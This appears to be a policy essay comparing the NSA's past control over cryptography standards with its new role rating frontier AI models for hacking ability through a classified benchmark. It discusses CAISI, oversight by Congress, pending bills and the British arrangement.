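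By November, CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. An informal reporting line gives Congress much less to examine than the written 1989 memorandum, which GAO could read and criticise in public.

Informal arrangements have advantages. New models appear every few months, and agencies would fall behind if they had to negotiate each change through Congress. Some people told AP that working more closely with the President could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The parallel with 1989 is also inexact, because much of the control over CAISI moved to the White House rather than to the NSA.

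The need to move quickly justifies flexible procedures, but not hiding who reports to whom. A statute on CAISI would help only if it covered the daily work, which the 1987 Act left to the agencies. It would have to specify who may stop a test or withhold a report, for how long, and whether they must tell Congress.

### Mistakes in a secret test

Outsiders found that the first Digital Signature Standard was too weak, that users could defeat Clipper's wiretap access, and that Dual EC could contain a trap door. To find these flaws, they needed the published text or, for Clipper, a working chip. Outsiders cannot examine the AI benchmark this way. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that NSA labels models through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". In his view, only the later step of handing over the model is voluntary.

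Suppose that the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60. A model could solve 65 if every task worked, but the testers have set up ten incorrectly, making them impossible to solve. If the broken tasks are typical of the rest, the model solves 58 or 59 and falls short. If the test were public, developers comparing results would soon notice that every model had failed the same ten tasks. With a classified test, a developer may see only the overall result, or not even that, since officials share assessments "as appropriate".

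If the government published the test tasks, developers could train their models on them. It could instead ask outsiders with security clearances to check the tasks, as it did with Clipper's secret cipher. Those reviewers did not study the chip's access field, where Matt Blaze found a weakness. Private review can answer a narrow technical question well and still miss a problem the reviewers weren't asked to look for.

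NSA could name the models it has designated, which would allow a further check without revealing any tasks. Outside testers could then compare the list with their own results and ask why NSA had designated one model but not a stronger one. Naming the models would probably tell attackers little. Anthropic itself said it was withholding the first version of Mythos because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws.

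### NSA's effect on the market

NSA's algorithm lists influenced what banks could buy, partly because both parties to an encrypted conversation need the same cipher. A hospital and the Pentagon can use different AI models, so a developer can refuse a military customer without losing the rest of the market. Anthropic, for example, declined to relax some limits on military use. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Anthropic was able to refuse, although the designation hurt the company.

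The testing programme may affect the market more than NSA's purchases do. Officials help choose the trusted partners that get a covered model early, and so influence which companies can strengthen their defences first. The White House has also left open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, out of the programme. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that it told developers this in August, on the same day that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI.

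Cairncross pointed out that start-ups rely on open models because they might otherwise lack access to the most advanced systems. That is a good reason not to burden small developers, but the exemption would also let a large developer avoid the programme by releasing a model openly. The developer could not take the model back if somebody later found it dangerous. Because the White House announced the exemption, it is weak evidence of NSA's power over the market. Of the lessons from cryptography, the one about NSA's influence as a buyer applies least to AI testing.

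### The case for NSA

NSA studies foreign hackers and breaks into foreign networks itself, so it knows what a real attack involves. A civilian tester might build a practice network from flaws that are already public. NSA could add defences that a particular foreign group has beaten, and could tell whether a model had done something that group could not. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, similarly said in IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* that the government as a whole has a unique view of security threats, and access to classified systems that companies lack.

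NSA also has staff and buildings cleared for this work. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CAISI is far smaller than NSA, and the head of NIST is running it for now.

Some of the material is dangerous to publish, since a task built on an unpatched flaw could show attackers how to exploit it. The NSA has long experience keeping such material secret.

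NSA's advice has also strengthened civilian standards, as with the S-boxes in DES and NIST's first hash function. NSA might similarly know that a model has learned an attack method that no public benchmark tests for. Even Budd, whose letter asked the White House to let CAISI publish, called NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and wanted the two agencies to work together.

All this is a strong case for having NSA build and run the most realistic hacking tests, but a weaker one for letting it decide how much hacking ability should trigger extra scrutiny. That decision means weighing the danger against the harm delay would do to hospitals, software companies and everyone else who could use the model, and NSA has no special knowledge of that harm.

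CAISI also has relevant experience. It had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that were never released, when it announced agreements with more companies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. It published an assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a month before the order. NSA's good advice on DES and the hash function went into published algorithms, so outsiders could eventually confirm that it was good.

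### Where the comparison fails

A cipher does not change after publication. DES was the same in 1998 as in 1977, so two decades of research by different people applied to the same cipher. AI developers, however, keep updating their models, adding tools and adjusting safeguards. NSA could approve AES in 2003 and rely on that approval until somebody found a better attack, but a model's rating may be out of date after its next update.

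Cryptographers also agree on what it means to break a cipher. They can count the steps in an attack and compare that number with the steps needed to try every key. AI testers have no comparable unit, and still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Experts could therefore disagree about a model's rating even if they had all seen the same test.

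Publication helps people trust a cipher but can make a benchmark unreliable. The open contests that produced AES and ML-KEM are therefore a poor model for developing test tasks. They are a better model for setting the rules around those tasks, since the government could publish the kinds of ability it measures and take comments on them. NIST's usual comment period of 30 to 90 days would be too long to repeat for every new model, but short enough for rules that last several years.

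Outsiders also need more help to check a model than to check a cipher. Independent evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and AP notes that AI companies can limit that access or stop using the evaluators. Government testers could therefore be more useful for AI than for cryptography, as long as they can report what they find.

The government divides authority over cryptography by a system's user and purpose. The largest difference with AI is that very different users can share the same model. A company can sell it to both the tax office and the armed forces, and a criminal can use it through a stolen account. There is no separate civilian model to leave to NIST, so authority over testing has to be divided by something other than the user.

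### Dividing the work

The government could divide the testing by type of risk, as President Biden's 2024 memorandum partly did. Experts would then test for the risks they know, and the testing could also cover risks that the 2026 order omits. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The NSA has no particular expertise in those areas.

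But dividing the testing by risk would leave hacking, the subject on which NSA has the greatest conflict of interest, entirely to NSA. Someone would also have to combine the results. If a model were harmless in the nuclear tests, worrying in the biological tests and just below the threshold in the hacking tests, the three agencies might each leave the decision to the others.

The government could instead have NSA measure what a model can do and leave the policy decision to a civilian official. NSA might report that a model had broken into seven of ten practice networks built to resemble those of power companies, and how much human help it had needed. The official would then decide whether those results were enough to make the model a covered model, and explain the decision in a record that Congress could read. This would let NSA keep control of its secrets without controlling the policy,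 much as the 1987 Act intended for cryptography.

Having NSA test the models and a civilian official make the decision would fail if the official simply accepted NSA's findings, much as NIST deferred to NSA over Dual EC. CAISI or another civilian agency would need enough testers of its own to repeat part of NSA's work and recognise a badly designed task. With those testers, this is the better arrangement, because it uses NSA's knowledge without letting NSA decide alone.

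### The Federation of American Scientists' plan

Mingyan Liu proposed a version of this in October, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Her plan has two parts:

- **Outside assessors.** The Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centres, which universities and non-profit companies run for the government under contract. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre at MITRE. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.
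- **Published criteria for trusted partners.** NIST, after consulting NSA and CISA, would publish the qualifications for early access to covered models, based on what an organisation does.

The assessors would have the clearances and secure buildings that most outside testers lack. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the companies whose models they assessed. Liu compares the plan to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use.

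These centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which would choose them and already has contracts with them. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, but those relationships could also discourage an assessor from telling an important customer that NSA's threshold is wrong. Sending the same classified report to NIST and the congressional intelligence committees would reduce that problem.

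An extra assessor would also take time. The order allows at most 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to IBM. Liu accepts the delay and considers it manageable because the centres already have staff and facilities. The centres could save more time by checking the benchmark once, before any model arrives, instead of repeating every test.

Her proposal for the trusted partners is easier to carry out, because the criteria contain no hacking tasks. The White House order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If NIST published the criteria, a rural hospital could see what it lacked, perhaps staff who could install security fixes quickly. Without published criteria, companies that already know the right officials have an advantage. For trusted partners, the plan would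 restore the 1987 relationship, with NIST writing public rules and the NSA advising.

### Bills in Congress

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI a basis in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The committee's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would let developers agree to classified or unclassified evaluations by CAISI. These would cover cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including several that the order's threshold does not cover. But the agreements would be voluntary, and the evaluation clause gives CAISI no part in NSA's decision about covered models.

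The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI gets now. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed a $100 million amendment, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. CAISI could end up as NIST did after 1987, with legal authority but too little money and staff to use it independently. The Senate Commerce Committee's bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), also covers the centre, under a title on voluntary standards and evaluation tools.

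The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make testing compulsory. The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with NSA and others, and developers would have to give NSA their covered models before release. NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30. A company could generally release its model only after following NSA's recommendations, as MeriTalk reports.

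The bill would formally return authority over the rules to Commerce, but NSA's recommendations would come close to a veto, as its objections did under the 1989 memorandum. The bill improves on the memorandum in one respect, by letting a company release its model if the government misses the review deadline. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also means that a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed NSA didn't finish its review in time.

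Other proposals would give the main role to different agencies. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a SAFE AI Act under which NIST would lead the testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Senate bill S. 2938 would place an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. That department has laboratories that do classified work, but spying on foreign networks is not its job, so it would avoid the worst of NSA's conflict of interest. It would still need NSA's knowledge of attacks.

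Two narrower bills stay closer to the roles that worked in cryptography, though neither would settle who rates the models. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes one that would have NIST write voluntary standards with industry and publish them on its website. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from Rep. Gottheimer's office, describes the other, which would have the NSA write a guide to protecting American AI from foreign adversaries.

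Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. President Trump can still veto any bill they pass, and a law that took control of the threshold away from NSA would override his own order.

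### The British arrangement

Britain also has a civilian tester, the AI Security Institute in the government's science and technology department, and a counterpart to NSA, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public and industry. *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, April 2026) reported that NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute. The institute's role in giving the intelligence side access resembles the role that Biden's memorandum gave NIST.

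The British institute can do this partly because it has more money. AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, which implies that the institute gets roughly $80 million a year. Obernolte's bill would raise CAISI's budget to about a quarter of that amount, and his withdrawn amendment would have raised it above the institute's.

The arrangement does not remove the conflict of interest, because GCHQ, like the NSA, both collects intelligence and protects its country's systems. The history of the Technical Working Group also shows that having a civilian point of contact does not reveal how much influence the intelligence agency has in private. But GCHQ's access to Mythos shows that a signals agency can get a frontier model without being the agency developers have to deal with.
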